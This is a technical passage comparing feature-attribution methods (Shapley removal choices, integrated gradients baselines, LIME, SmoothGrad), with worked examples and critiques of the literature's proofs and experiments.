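For x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 2), with standard normal features, independence is what matters. If r = 0, all three operations give Shapley values of (1, 1). If r = 0.5, they give three different answers:

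| Removal operation | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at the mean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The sums differ because the output is 0 at the mean input but averages 0.5 over the data. Conditional removal gives x₁ no credit because x₁ is 1, which is its expected value when x₂ is 2.

For a linear model, marginal and conditional removal agree whenever knowing some features does not change the average of the others. Sarpong and Commey write that the two agree only when the features are independent, which is slightly too strong.

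### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but often approximated it with marginal removal. Researchers have argued ever since about whether that approximation was a flaw.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue that v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. They use the conditional expectation because it has the smallest expected squared error. Marginal removal ignores dependence between features, which is common in real data, and they warn that it can produce "very wrong" explanations even for a linear model. They extended KernelSHAP to estimate the conditional version.

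Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. Their argument treats the model as a device with input slots. To learn what some inputs do, set them to the values of interest and leave the other slots alone, so that those keep their usual joint distribution. In the notation of causal inference, this is

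E[f | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, z_R)]

where "do" means setting a variable instead of merely observing it. The right-hand side is marginal removal. Conditioning would also change what goes into the other slots, and so mix their influence with that of the kept features. The argument requires no knowledge of whether height causes weight in actual patients, since it concerns only the numbers fed to the model.

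Sundararajan and Najmi add a requirement, which they call Dummy, that a feature the model never uses must score zero. If a lender leaves out an attribute that it is required to exclude from its model, conditional Shapley values could still make the model appear to rely on it. Shapley's axioms don't prevent this, because they apply to the value function, and the conditional value function can depend on a feature that the model ignores.

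Their other objection is that, in practice, conditioning on continuous features can make the scores uninformative. An applicant's exact income or age may occur nowhere else in the training data, so conditioning on any one of these values leaves only the applicant's own row. The first feature in the order then gets all the credit, and after averaging over the orders every feature has the same score, whatever the model does. Averaging over similar applicants avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the applicants have to be. Better estimators now exist, but as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, the conditional distribution is typically unknown, so any conditional score also depends on an estimate of it.

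*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the best case against marginal removal, which runs the model on spliced inputs, such as a handwritten digit with some pixels taken from another digit. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its output there may be meaningless.

They tested this on synthetic data with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden bit. The outliers were the 1 per cent of rows in which the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, identified every outlier. A correct explanation should give those five features the five largest scores. With marginal removal, about a quarter of the explanations failed at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional removal failed far less often.

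Splicing rows with opposite bits produces inputs that break the pattern, and the forest arguably flags them correctly, so the problem here may not be the uncontrolled model behaviour away from the data that Frye and colleagues blame. The marginal scores may describe the forest accurately and still explain poorly why this row is unusual.

This is still better evidence than most of the numerical tests in the dispute. Aas and colleagues measure error against the conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues measure it against each feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value. These choices of benchmark guarantee that each group finds its own method more accurate.

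Frye and colleagues also point out that two models can agree on all real inputs and still get different marginal scores. In the earlier example with r = 1, the two features are always equal, so the models x₁ and x₂ make the same predictions. Marginal removal gives all the credit to x₁ in one model and to x₂ in the other, while conditional removal splits it equally in both.

A developer could exploit this to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data, but the marginal score for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero. The two networks had similar conditional scores.

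Frye and colleagues consider credit to an unused feature a merit, because it measures how far the model relies on the information in the feature, whichever column supplies it. This is a good reply, but it also limits what conditional scores can show. They help an auditor find out whether predictions carry information about sex, but not whether the model uses the sex column, since a model that uses that column and one that reconstructs sex from other columns can score the same.

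Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right way to remove a feature depends on how the explanation will be used. For a rejected loan applicant they recommend marginal removal, because the applicant wants to know about the lender's actual model. They trained a logistic regression on loan records, ranked each applicant's features by attribution score, and reset up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

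That result was almost guaranteed because the log odds are linear in the features, so a feature's marginal score equals the drop in the log odds when that feature is reset to its mean. The test also includes changes that applicants can't make, such as changing their age.

Their second case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug, where the model is only a means of learning about biology. They used real expression data for 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response from 40 of them. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 genes.

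But Chen and colleagues got similar results from marginal scores by switching to an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. To learn about the data, it may be easier to change the model than the explanation method.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that conditional scores can credit a feature the model never uses. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then explained it both with and without body mass index in the list of features. Including body mass index gave it credit and lowered the other features' scores, although the model was the same. They suggest that this could help detect proxies for an excluded sensitive attribute, but concede that ordinary correlation analysis can do so too.

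The answer does seem to depend on the use, but Frye and colleagues show that conditional scores are "true to the data" alone only if the model is optimal. In that case, v(S) is the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. They checked this on survey data by predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. Shapley values based on the accuracy of 1,024 separately trained models, one for each set of features, matched the conditional scores of a single model. For a poor model, conditional scores mix the patterns in the data with the model's mistakes.

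One attempted compromise, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), multiplies the model's output by the data density p, so that unrealistic inputs count for little. The drawback is that the scores add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), a quantity few users will want to explain.

Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, use marginal removal by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The *shapr* (2025) package instead specialises in conditional removal, and its documentation paper describes marginal values as misleading when features are highly dependent.

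### Moving the baseline

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT do not require a choice between marginal and conditional removal, but they do require a baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse their rankings of the features. A network with a single unit, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), outputs 2 at the input (2, 1).

From the baseline (0, 0), the unit's input rises by 3 and its output by 2. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies each feature's change by the ratio 2/3, which gives (4/3, 2/3). Integrated gradients gives the same scores, because the unit is active along two-thirds of the line. From the baseline (1.5, 0), the unit is active throughout, and both methods give (0.5, 1), so x₁ now has half the score of x₂ instead of twice its score.

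*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) shows the same sensitivity in a trained network. The data came from Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, where X₂ averages 2. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gave X₂ a score roughly equal to its value. With the mean as the baseline, the score was roughly X₂'s difference from 2, so in a row where X₂ is exactly 2, its score fell from about 2 to about 0. DeepLIFT behaved very similarly.

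In further simulations, most methods' scores correlated closely with the true effects once the features averaged zero, although those from plain gradients did not. Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement between methods is "mainly caused by different baselines". But their simulations had no interactions or correlated features, so this is good evidence only for additive models with independent inputs.

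A baseline can also hide a feature completely, as zero hid the black ball from gradient times input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal, but which integrated gradients ignores if the baseline is all zeros. For images, the article compares several alternatives to a single-colour baseline, each with its own weakness. Using a blurred copy of the picture favours fine detail over smooth areas. Using the image furthest from the original in pixel values avoids hiding any colour, but that image contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents absence.

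The choice of baseline can have a large effect on benchmark results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports scores for integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet pictures, using a measure based on inserting and deleting the highest-scoring pixels. The method scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, where higher is better. Like the deletion test, this measure can't establish which baseline is right, but a comparison between two methods means little if their baselines differ.

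To avoid relying on a single baseline, one can draw many from the data and average the scores. For integrated gradients, this is called expected gradients, and for baseline Shapley values, it gives exactly the marginal Shapley values.

Averaging can give different scores to two features that have equal values and that the model treats identically, and even critics of conditional removal disagree about whether this is a flaw. Let the model be x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. Suppose x₁ is 2 in 90 per cent of the data and x₂ is 2 in 10 per cent. At the input (2, 2), the scores are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues answer that the rarer value contributes more to the prediction's distance from the average, which is convincing if the user wants that distance explained.

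Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline partly because the analyst can tailor it to the user. For a rejected loan applicant, the analyst can set the baseline's age to the applicant's own, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also favors an explicit baseline because it makes the question explicit, but finds the choice difficult for systems such as the weather, which have no obvious neutral state. A forecaster might compare today's conditions with the average for the date, a reference forecast or another run of the same model, depending on the purpose.

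## Attribution as a linear fit over a neighbourhood

The removal framework leaves out every method that uses derivatives, so it doesn't help explain why integrated gradients and LIME differ. Curve fitting is a more promising common framework, because a gradient already gives the slopes of the linear function that best fits a model very close to one input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) extend this idea in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* to eight methods, four that use derivatives and four that only rerun the model.

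They call the common scheme local function approximation. To explain a model f at an input x, the analyst picks the simple model g that minimises

E over ξ of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)

Here ξ is random noise that alters the input, and the loss ℓ measures how poorly g approximates f on the altered input. The coefficients of g are the attribution scores. The analyst makes four choices: the class of simple models, the distribution of the noise, the loss, and whether to add the noise to the input or multiply the input by it. All eight methods use a linear g, so they can differ only in the other three choices.

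Han and colleagues require the loss to have an expected value of zero exactly when f and g agree on every altered input. If the model is itself linear and the noise reaches enough inputs, this ensures that the best surrogate is the model itself. They also require f and g to take the same kind of input, and they recommend testing the surrogate on altered inputs not used in the fit. To their knowledge, LIME software doesn't do this test.

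The table gives their placement of the eight methods.

| Method | Altered input | Noise ξ | What the surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x + ξ | Normal, standard deviation σ | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x + ξ | Normal, standard deviation σ | Gradients |
| Gradient | x + ξ | Normal, σ shrinking to 0 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | x · ξ | One number, uniform from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
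| Gradient times input | x · ξ | One number, uniform from a to 1, with a rising to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | x · ξ | Masks, likelier the closer they stay to the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | x · ξ | Masks, drawn with the Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | x · ξ | Masks that keep one feature | Outputs |

When ξ has one entry per feature, x · ξ is the feature-by-feature product. "Outputs" means the ordinary squared error between f and g. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) introduces C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features that adds normally distributed noise instead of switching features off, weights all samples equally and has no sparsity penalty.

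Multiplying a feature by zero sets it to zero, so the last five rows assume a zero baseline. For any other baseline x′, the analyst has to apply the noise ξ to the difference x − x′, so the perturbed input is x′ + ξ · (x − x′).

### Matching gradients

For the methods that use derivatives, Han and colleagues measure the squared distance between the gradients of f and g with respect to the noise. Researchers had used this gradient-matching loss to train generative models and to copy one network into another. The reasoning is that two functions with the same gradient throughout a region can differ there only by a constant, which doesn't affect the scores.

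SmoothGrad follows in two lines. The gradient of f(x + ξ) with respect to the noise is the model's ordinary gradient at the altered input, and a linear surrogate has the same gradient w everywhere. The fit therefore minimises

E ‖ ∇f(x + ξ) − w ‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = E[∇f(x + ξ)], the average gradient over noisy copies of the input. This average is SmoothGrad, which approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks.

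When the noise multiplies the input, the chain rule brings in the feature values. The derivative of f(x · ξ) with respect to ξᵢ is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at the altered input, so the same minimisation gives

wᵢ = xᵢ · E[ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x · ξ) ]

If the altered inputs are spread evenly along the straight line from zero to x, the attributions are integrated gradients with a zero baseline. If the inputs are clustered next to x, the attributions are gradient times input.

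Both derivations use the fact that the average of a random quantity minimises the expected squared distance to it, so any method that averages something is a fit in this sense. The Shapley value, for example, is the number with the smallest average squared distance to a feature's marginal contributions over all orders. The algebra alone therefore doesn't show that a method approximates the model. A link between matching the model's gradients and matching its function could show this. The link holds for SmoothGrad because normal noise moves the input in every direction, but this reasoning doesn't apply to integrated gradients, which moves the input only along a line.

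### Integrated gradients and the line segment

The function f = x₁² − x₂² is zero at every point (α, α) on the straight line from the zero baseline to the input (1, 1), because α² − α² = 0. A surrogate with both weights at zero therefore matches the model exactly on that line.

Integrated gradients gives scores of (1, −1), because the partial derivatives along the line are 2α and −2α, which average 1 and −1. The surrogate with these weights is also zero on the whole segment, but the same is true for any weights (c, −c). The outputs on the segment therefore don't determine c. Integrated gradients gets c = 1 because partial derivatives measure the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed, which moves the input off the segment.

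Therefore, no procedure can recover integrated gradients from the model's outputs on the segment alone. This f and a model that always outputs 0 have the same outputs there, but only the second gets scores of (0, 0). An analyst who could run the model but not differentiate it would also have to try inputs slightly to the side of the segment.

The example also violates the framework's rule for losses. With weights (1, −1), the surrogate equals the model at every altered input, so the loss should be zero. But the model's gradient is (2α, −2α) and the surrogate's is (1, −1), so the loss, which is the expected squared distance between them, is 2/3. In their proof that the loss obeys the rule, Han and colleagues differentiate the equation f = g. That step is valid if the two functions agree throughout a region, but not if they agree only along a line.

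The scores are still reasonable, because feature x₁ raised the output by 1 and x₂ lowered it by 1, and a pair of zeros would have hidden these two cancelling effects. But "the average slope in each feature, measured at points on the segment" describes integrated gradients more accurately than "a linear fit to the model on the segment".

Something similar happens in image networks. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) reports measurements for one photograph along the line from a black picture to the full image. Over the last 70 per cent of the line, the slope along it is close to zero while the full gradient stays large. Most of that gradient must therefore be perpendicular to the line, but it can still add to the scores of individual pixels while the output barely changes. The paper treats this as a source of noise in the heat maps.

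The noise ξ for integrated gradients is also defined inconsistently, as a single number in the table but with one coordinate per feature in the proof. The two definitions give different fits in the running example, x₁²·x₂ at (1, 2).

When the noise ξ is a single number, the derivative of f(ξx) with respect to ξ is also a single number, the slope of f along the line from 0 to x. The proof treats the surrogate as a function of the noise, so the surrogate's derivative is the sum of its weights. The best fit makes this sum equal to f(x) − f(0), which is the completeness property, but it doesn't determine the individual weights. If f(x) − f(0) is 2 and there are two features, any two scores that add up to 2 satisfy completeness.

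When each feature has its own independently drawn coordinate, the altered inputs fill the whole rectangle between (0, 0) and (1, 2). The quantity to average is 4ξ₁ξ₂ for x₁, which averages 1, and 2ξ₁² for x₂, which averages 2/3. The resulting scores, (1, 2/3), sum to 5/3 instead of 2, so they do not satisfy completeness. Integrated gradients gives (4/3, 2/3). Its score for x₁ is higher because the two coordinates are always equal on the straight line, and the average of α² is 1/3, while the average of a product of two independent coordinates is 1/4.

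The derivation works if each feature has its own coordinate to differentiate but all the coordinates are equal within each sample. The proof doesn't state this condition, and the table can't represent it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reprints the table with the single number unchanged. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) derives LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient from squared error on outputs, without gradient matching. It does not cover integrated gradients.

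### Matching outputs on masks

For LIME and KernelSHAP, the noise is a mask and the surrogate is a linear function of it. The fit minimises the weighted squared error from LIME's own definition, without the sparsity penalty. The equivalence is mostly a matter of definition, as Han and colleagues say. LIME weights each mask's error, while the framework draws masks with probability proportional to that weight, so the two expected errors differ only by a constant factor. KernelSHAP's infinite weights for the empty and full masks can't serve as probabilities, so the analyst has to impose the exact match at those two masks separately.

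Small departures from the definition can change the scores. Han and colleagues write the surrogate without an intercept, which forces it to predict zero for the empty mask. In the running example, LIME with an intercept gives each feature a score of 2/(1 + a), where a is the factor by which each removed feature lowers a mask's weight. Without the intercept, the score is 2/(2 + a). If all masks count equally (a = 1), removing the intercept lowers the score from 1 to 2/3, even though the neighbourhood and loss are the same. The framework also gives every mask the same chance of being sampled before weighting, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues first choose at random how many features to draw and then which ones, which produces nearly empty masks more often.

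Sampling masks uniformly and weighting them gives the same scores as drawing them in proportion to their weights only as the number of samples grows very large. Tan and colleagues show that the two can differ widely in practice. At LIME's default setting for images, a mask that removes one patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a mask that removes half of 20 patches has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. With 20 patches, uniform sampling produces a mask that removes at most one patch only about twice in 100,000 draws, so almost every sampled mask has a negligible weight. The penalty that keeps the surrogate's coefficients small then dominates the fit and pulls the scores towards zero. In one of their examples, two runs of 16,384 samples each, differing only in the random seed, produced explanations with an overlap below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing masks in proportion to their weights reaches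 the same limit with far fewer samples. Some of the disagreement that users see between LIME and other methods is therefore probably due to sampling error rather than the choice of neighbourhood.

Occlusion fits the scheme least well. Its row in the table combines masks that keep a single feature with squared error on outputs. Taken literally, this sets each weight to the output when only that feature is present, which gives (0, 0) in the running example, whereas occlusion gives (2, 2). To obtain occlusion's scores, Han and colleagues change the target in their proof, so that the surrogate has to match the drop f(x) − f(x with feature i removed) instead of the model's output. With one mask and one weight per feature, the surrogate can fit any target exactly, so it reproduces the occlusion scores without approximating f.

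In the removal framework, the fit keeps the model's output as the target but uses only the full mask and the masks that remove one feature. With an intercept, the surrogate has as many coefficients as there are outputs to fit, so it matches them all exactly. In the running example, the surrogate is −2 + 2z₁ + 2z₂, which correctly gives 2 for the full input and 0 when either feature is missing. But it predicts −2 for the empty mask, where the model outputs 0. This error is the same double counting that makes occlusion's scores add up to 4.

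### Weights or weights times input

As the investment example showed, methods can disagree even about a linear model. For 3x₁ + 5x₂ at the input (2, 1), C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the gradient give (3, 5). With a zero baseline, the other five methods give (6, 5), which reverses the ranking of the two features. The neighbourhood can't cause this difference, because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere.

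The difference depends on whether the linear fit is a function of the noise or of the altered input. When the noise multiplies the input, the model's output is 3 · 2ξ₁ + 5 · 1ξ₂, which has weights 6 and 5 as a function of the noise, but 3 and 5 as a function of the altered input. Han and colleagues define gradient matching with g evaluated at the altered input, but they evaluate it at the noise in their proofs and point out that the five methods implicitly do so too. The choice does not affect the weights for additive noise, because raising the noise by 1 also raises the altered input by 1.

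If the fit used the altered input throughout, integrated gradients would lose its final multiplication and return the average gradient along the line. Gradient times input would become the gradient. KernelSHAP's scores, with a zero baseline, would each be divided by the feature's value. A feature whose value is zero scores zero when the noise is the variable, but it would have no defined score with the altered input, because multiplying zero by noise never changes it.

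Han and colleagues object that LIME's original formulation is not true function approximation because it fits a function of masks to a model with continuous inputs. But the same objection applies to all five multiplicative methods in their table, which fit a function of the noise to a function of the input. The simplest repair is to fit the surrogate g to h(ξ) = f(x · ξ), the model's output as a function of how much of each feature is present. The objection then no longer applies, because g and h take the same inputs.

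The weights in the repaired version describe only the features as they occur in this input, not the slopes of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues intended this for LIME. They separate the features a model uses from the ones an explanation should mention, because a text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, whereas anyone can understand that a word is present or absent. The case for this approach is less clear for continuous data such as income or blood pressure, where Han and colleagues prefer methods that return the weights themselves, because those methods recover a linear model exactly.

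### Two clusters of methods

Han and colleagues tested the framework on two datasets. The first, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 records of countries between 2000 and 2015, and the models predict life expectancy from 20 features. The second, from the credit-scoring company FICO, covers 9,871 applications for a home equity line of credit (HELOC), and the models use 24 features to predict whether the applicant made payments without falling 90 days behind. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units each.

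In the first experiment, Han and colleagues explained 100 randomly chosen test points and computed each explanation twice, once with Captum, a standard library from Meta, and once by numerically minimising the loss in the table. For methods that need altered inputs, both versions used 1,000 per point. The two versions of each method's explanations were very close, and closer than explanations from different methods. The released code covers seven of the eight methods, all but C-LIME.

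When Han and colleagues compared the methods with each other, SmoothGrad and the gradient formed one cluster, and LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input formed another. They found much the same pattern for both datasets, all the models and two measures of distance, one of which ignores the overall size of the scores.

The second experiment used the regressions. On the WHO data, the scores from SmoothGrad and the gradient matched the linear model's weights, and those from the other five methods matched the weights times the input. The logistic regression on the HELOC data gave similar results. The linear model's result follows from the arithmetic above, so it is more a check on the software than a test of the theory.

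The first experiment could have failed, but it was not a hard test. On the WHO data, the networks' squared error was only about 16 per cent below the linear regression's. On the HELOC data, they classified 75 per cent of applicants correctly, against 74 per cent for logistic regression. Networks that improve so little on linear models may well be nearly linear themselves, and on a linear model with a zero baseline all five methods in the second cluster agree exactly. On x₁²·x₂ they disagree badly, with gradient times input giving (4, 2), integrated gradients (4/3, 2/3) and KernelSHAP (1, 1). The agreement within the cluster is therefore good evidence about models like these, but only weak evidence about models with strong interactions. The close match for integrated gradients also can't show which version of the noise is right, because the versions would be hard to tell apart on a nearly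 linear model.

*What does LIME really see in images?* supports this reading. It calculates that, for a smooth image model, LIME's score for a patch is approximately the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. The derivation replaces the model with a linear function whose slopes are the average gradients along the line from the altered image to the original. For this function, LIME returns each slope times the change in the feature, as would the other methods in the cluster. This explains why LIME and integrated gradients stay close when the linear function approximates the model well, but gives no reason to expect them to when it doesn't.

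Han and colleagues conclude that methods disagree because they approximate the model over different neighbourhoods with different losses. This is formally correct, since they count the choice of variable as part of the loss, but it emphasises the wrong factors for their own data. The largest pattern they found, the gap between the clusters, persists for a linear model, where the neighbourhood is irrelevant and squared error and gradient matching give the same weights. A user who compares SmoothGrad with KernelSHAP should multiply SmoothGrad's scores by the feature values before looking for other causes of disagreement.

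### The excluded methods

Han and colleagues list several popular methods that are not local function approximations, among them DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM. Their argument about DeepLIFT and LRP is a strong one. A fit depends only on the function being fitted, so it always satisfies implementation invariance, which DeepLIFT and LRP do not. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the failure with two networks that compute the same function:

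- ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )
- ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The inner expressions differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0. At the input (3, 1) both output 1. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (3/2, −1/2) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second, because the constant 1 enters at different layers and changes the ratios that the rule passes back. Integrated gradients gives (3/2, −1/2) for both. DeepLIFT can match a method in the table on particular networks, but no choice of neighbourhood and loss could reproduce it on every network.

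This is consistent with Lundberg and Lee, who put DeepLIFT and LRP in the same class as LIME, and with Sarpong and Commey, who add integrated gradients to that class. A method belongs to the class if its explanations have a particular format, while Han and colleagues ask whether its scores minimise an error.

Heat maps of absolute gradients also fall outside the framework. A surrogate with no negative weights can't match a model with a negative slope, so the corresponding loss can be zero even when f and g differ.

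The case against Grad-CAM is weaker. This method builds a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer of an image network, using the gradient of a class's score with respect to that layer. Han and colleagues group it with methods whose output is independent of the model, citing *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020). That paper's argument is about logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily.

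That is a serious objection to explaining a single logit. But it applies just as much to the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which Srinivas and Fleuret name and the table includes. Explaining the probability instead of the logit avoids the objection, whatever the method. Grad-CAM does depend on the model in the ordinary sense. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested whether explanations change when a network's parameters or training labels are randomised. Grad-CAM and the gradient passed, while guided backpropagation, which is also on the list, failed. A better reason to exclude Grad-CAM, which also applies to DeepLIFT, is that it uses an internal layer, so its heat map can depend on how the network is built as well as on the function the network computes.

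## When fits to perturbed inputs converge to gradients

C-LIME and SmoothGrad probe a model over the same neighbourhood, normal noise around the input, but C-LIME fits the model's outputs while SmoothGrad averages its gradients. With unlimited samples this difference disappears. Agarwal and colleagues prove that both methods then return

Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where a is a random input drawn from a normal distribution with mean x and covariance matrix Σ. If the noise is independent across features with variance σ², feature i's score is cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ². An analyst can therefore estimate SmoothGrad's scores for a model that only answers queries, such as a commercial credit-scoring service, without access to its gradients.

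### The proof

C-LIME's formula comes from ordinary regression. With one feature, the least-squares line through the points (a, f(a)) has a slope equal to the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a. With several features, each slope can be computed separately because independent noise keeps the features uncorrelated.

For SmoothGrad, the formula is Stein's lemma, which follows from integration by parts. In one dimension, the normal density p with mean x and variance σ² has the derivative

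p′(a) = −(a − x) · p(a) / σ²

Integrating by parts moves the derivative from f to p:

E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a) p(a) da = −∫ f(a) p′(a) da = E[(a − x) f(a)] / σ² = cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

The boundary terms vanish as long as f grows more slowly than the density shrinks. The chain starts with SmoothGrad's expected score and ends with C-LIME's slope. With several features, we can apply the same argument to each one while holding the others fixed.

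In the running example, x₁²·x₂ at (1, 2), write the altered input as (1 + ε₁, 2 + ε₂). The partial derivatives are 2(1 + ε₁)(2 + ε₂), which averages 4, and (1 + ε₁)², which averages 1 + σ². For C-LIME, the covariances with the output are

E[ε₁(1 + ε₁)²(2 + ε₂)] = 4σ²
E[ε₂(1 + ε₁)²(2 + ε₂)] = (1 + σ²)σ²

because odd powers of the noise average zero. Dividing by σ² gives (4, 1 + σ²) again. As σ shrinks, both methods approach the gradient, (4, 1).

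The formula for p′ holds only for the normal distribution. For example, take f = x³ at x = 0, with uniform noise between −h and h. The average gradient is h², but the fitted slope is 0.6h². Tan and colleagues offer versions of LIME with uniform and Laplace noise. Their fitted slopes do not in general match the average gradient over the same noise, but for smooth models they still approach the gradient as the noise shrinks.

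### Sample sizes and the order of limits

Agarwal and colleagues also bound the number of samples m needed to get within a distance e of the expected scores with probability 1 − δ. For SmoothGrad, it is enough that m exceeds a constant times (G/e)² · ln(n/δ), where n is the number of features and G is the greatest length of the gradient. For C-LIME, with outputs between −1 and 1, their bound is a constant times

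n · ln(n/δ) / min(eσ², eσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²

SmoothGrad's bound does not depend on the noise level σ, while C-LIME's grows like 1/σ⁶ as the noise shrinks. The dependence on ‖x‖, the input's distance from zero, must be an artefact of the proof, because in a fit with an intercept, shifting the input and the model together leaves the slopes unchanged.

In their experiments, the two methods agreed after far fewer samples than the bounds suggest. They trained small neural networks, with ten units per hidden layer, on simulated data with two features, on records of 10,503 Polish companies to predict bankruptcy, and on 12,330 online shopping sessions to predict purchases. With σ² = 1, the two methods' explanations were nearly identical on all three datasets after about 100 samples. The features in the two real datasets also had variance 1, so this is a fair test of the theorem over a wide neighbourhood.

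They then tried variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on the bankruptcy data, and the two methods converged fastest with the least noise. The C-LIME bound predicts the opposite, and they suspect that their worst-case analysis is the reason for the mismatch. A more specific explanation starts from the random error in a fitted slope, which is roughly r/(σ√m), where r is the typical distance of the outputs from the fitted line. If the model is smooth and always gives the same output for the same input, r comes only from curvature and shrinks in proportion to σ², so the error shrinks in proportion to σ.

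The result reverses if the outputs are noisy, for example because the model rounds them or has a random component. Then r stops shrinking at some level τ, and the error τ/(σ√m) grows without limit as the neighbourhood narrows. If the outputs in the running example have noise with standard deviation τ = 0.01 and the analyst draws m = 100 samples, the slopes have an error of about 0.1 when σ = 0.01. When σ = 0.0001, the error is about 10, while the true slope for x₁ is 4.

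Small samples cause errors even without output noise if the analyst estimates the covariance formula directly, by averaging (aᵢ − xᵢ)f(a) and dividing by σ². The sampled perturbations never average exactly to zero, and the formula multiplies their average by f(x)/σ². In the running example, where f(x) = 2, 100 samples with σ = 0.01 give an error of about 20. Fitting an intercept removes this error.

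Adding a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared slopes, to the quantity being minimised changes the limit again. Agarwal and colleagues show that the penalty multiplies every score by σ²/(σ² + λ). This halves the scores when λ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, and they go to zero if σ shrinks while λ stays fixed. The scores converge to the gradient only if the analyst first lets the sample grow and the penalty vanish, and then shrinks σ. SmoothGrad avoids these problems because it never divides by σ.

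Narrow neighbourhoods also make the scores less robust. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for two inputs a distance D apart, the expected scores differ by at most a fixed multiple of GD/σ, regardless of the number of features. They give the multiple as 1/2, which is too small. For f = |x|, where G = 1, the expected score near zero changes at a rate of about 0.80/σ. Their proof uses the total variation distance between two densities where it should use the integral of their absolute difference, which is twice as large. With this correction, the bound holds with a multiple of 1.

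The robustness test compared each explanation with those of ten nearby inputs. The largest difference, averaged over the test data, fell towards zero as the number of samples grew. It levelled off sooner and at a lower value for SmoothGrad than for C-LIME.

### Kinks and jumps

A network built from ReLUs is continuous but has kinks, where its slope changes abruptly. The theorem still holds, because random noise lands exactly on a kink with probability zero. However, the limit may differ from the gradient that software returns. For example, ReLU(x) has slope 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so at x = 0 both SmoothGrad and C-LIME give 1/2 for every σ, while most software returns 0.

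Inputs near a kink are more common than inputs exactly on one. At x = 0.1, the expected score is 0.54 with σ = 1 and 0.84 with σ = 0.1. It approaches the true slope of 1 only when σ is much smaller than the distance to the kink. In a full network, the expected scores average the slopes of the surrounding linear pieces, weighted by how often the perturbed inputs land in each. Agarwal and colleagues' networks used ELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, so their experiments provide little evidence about this case.

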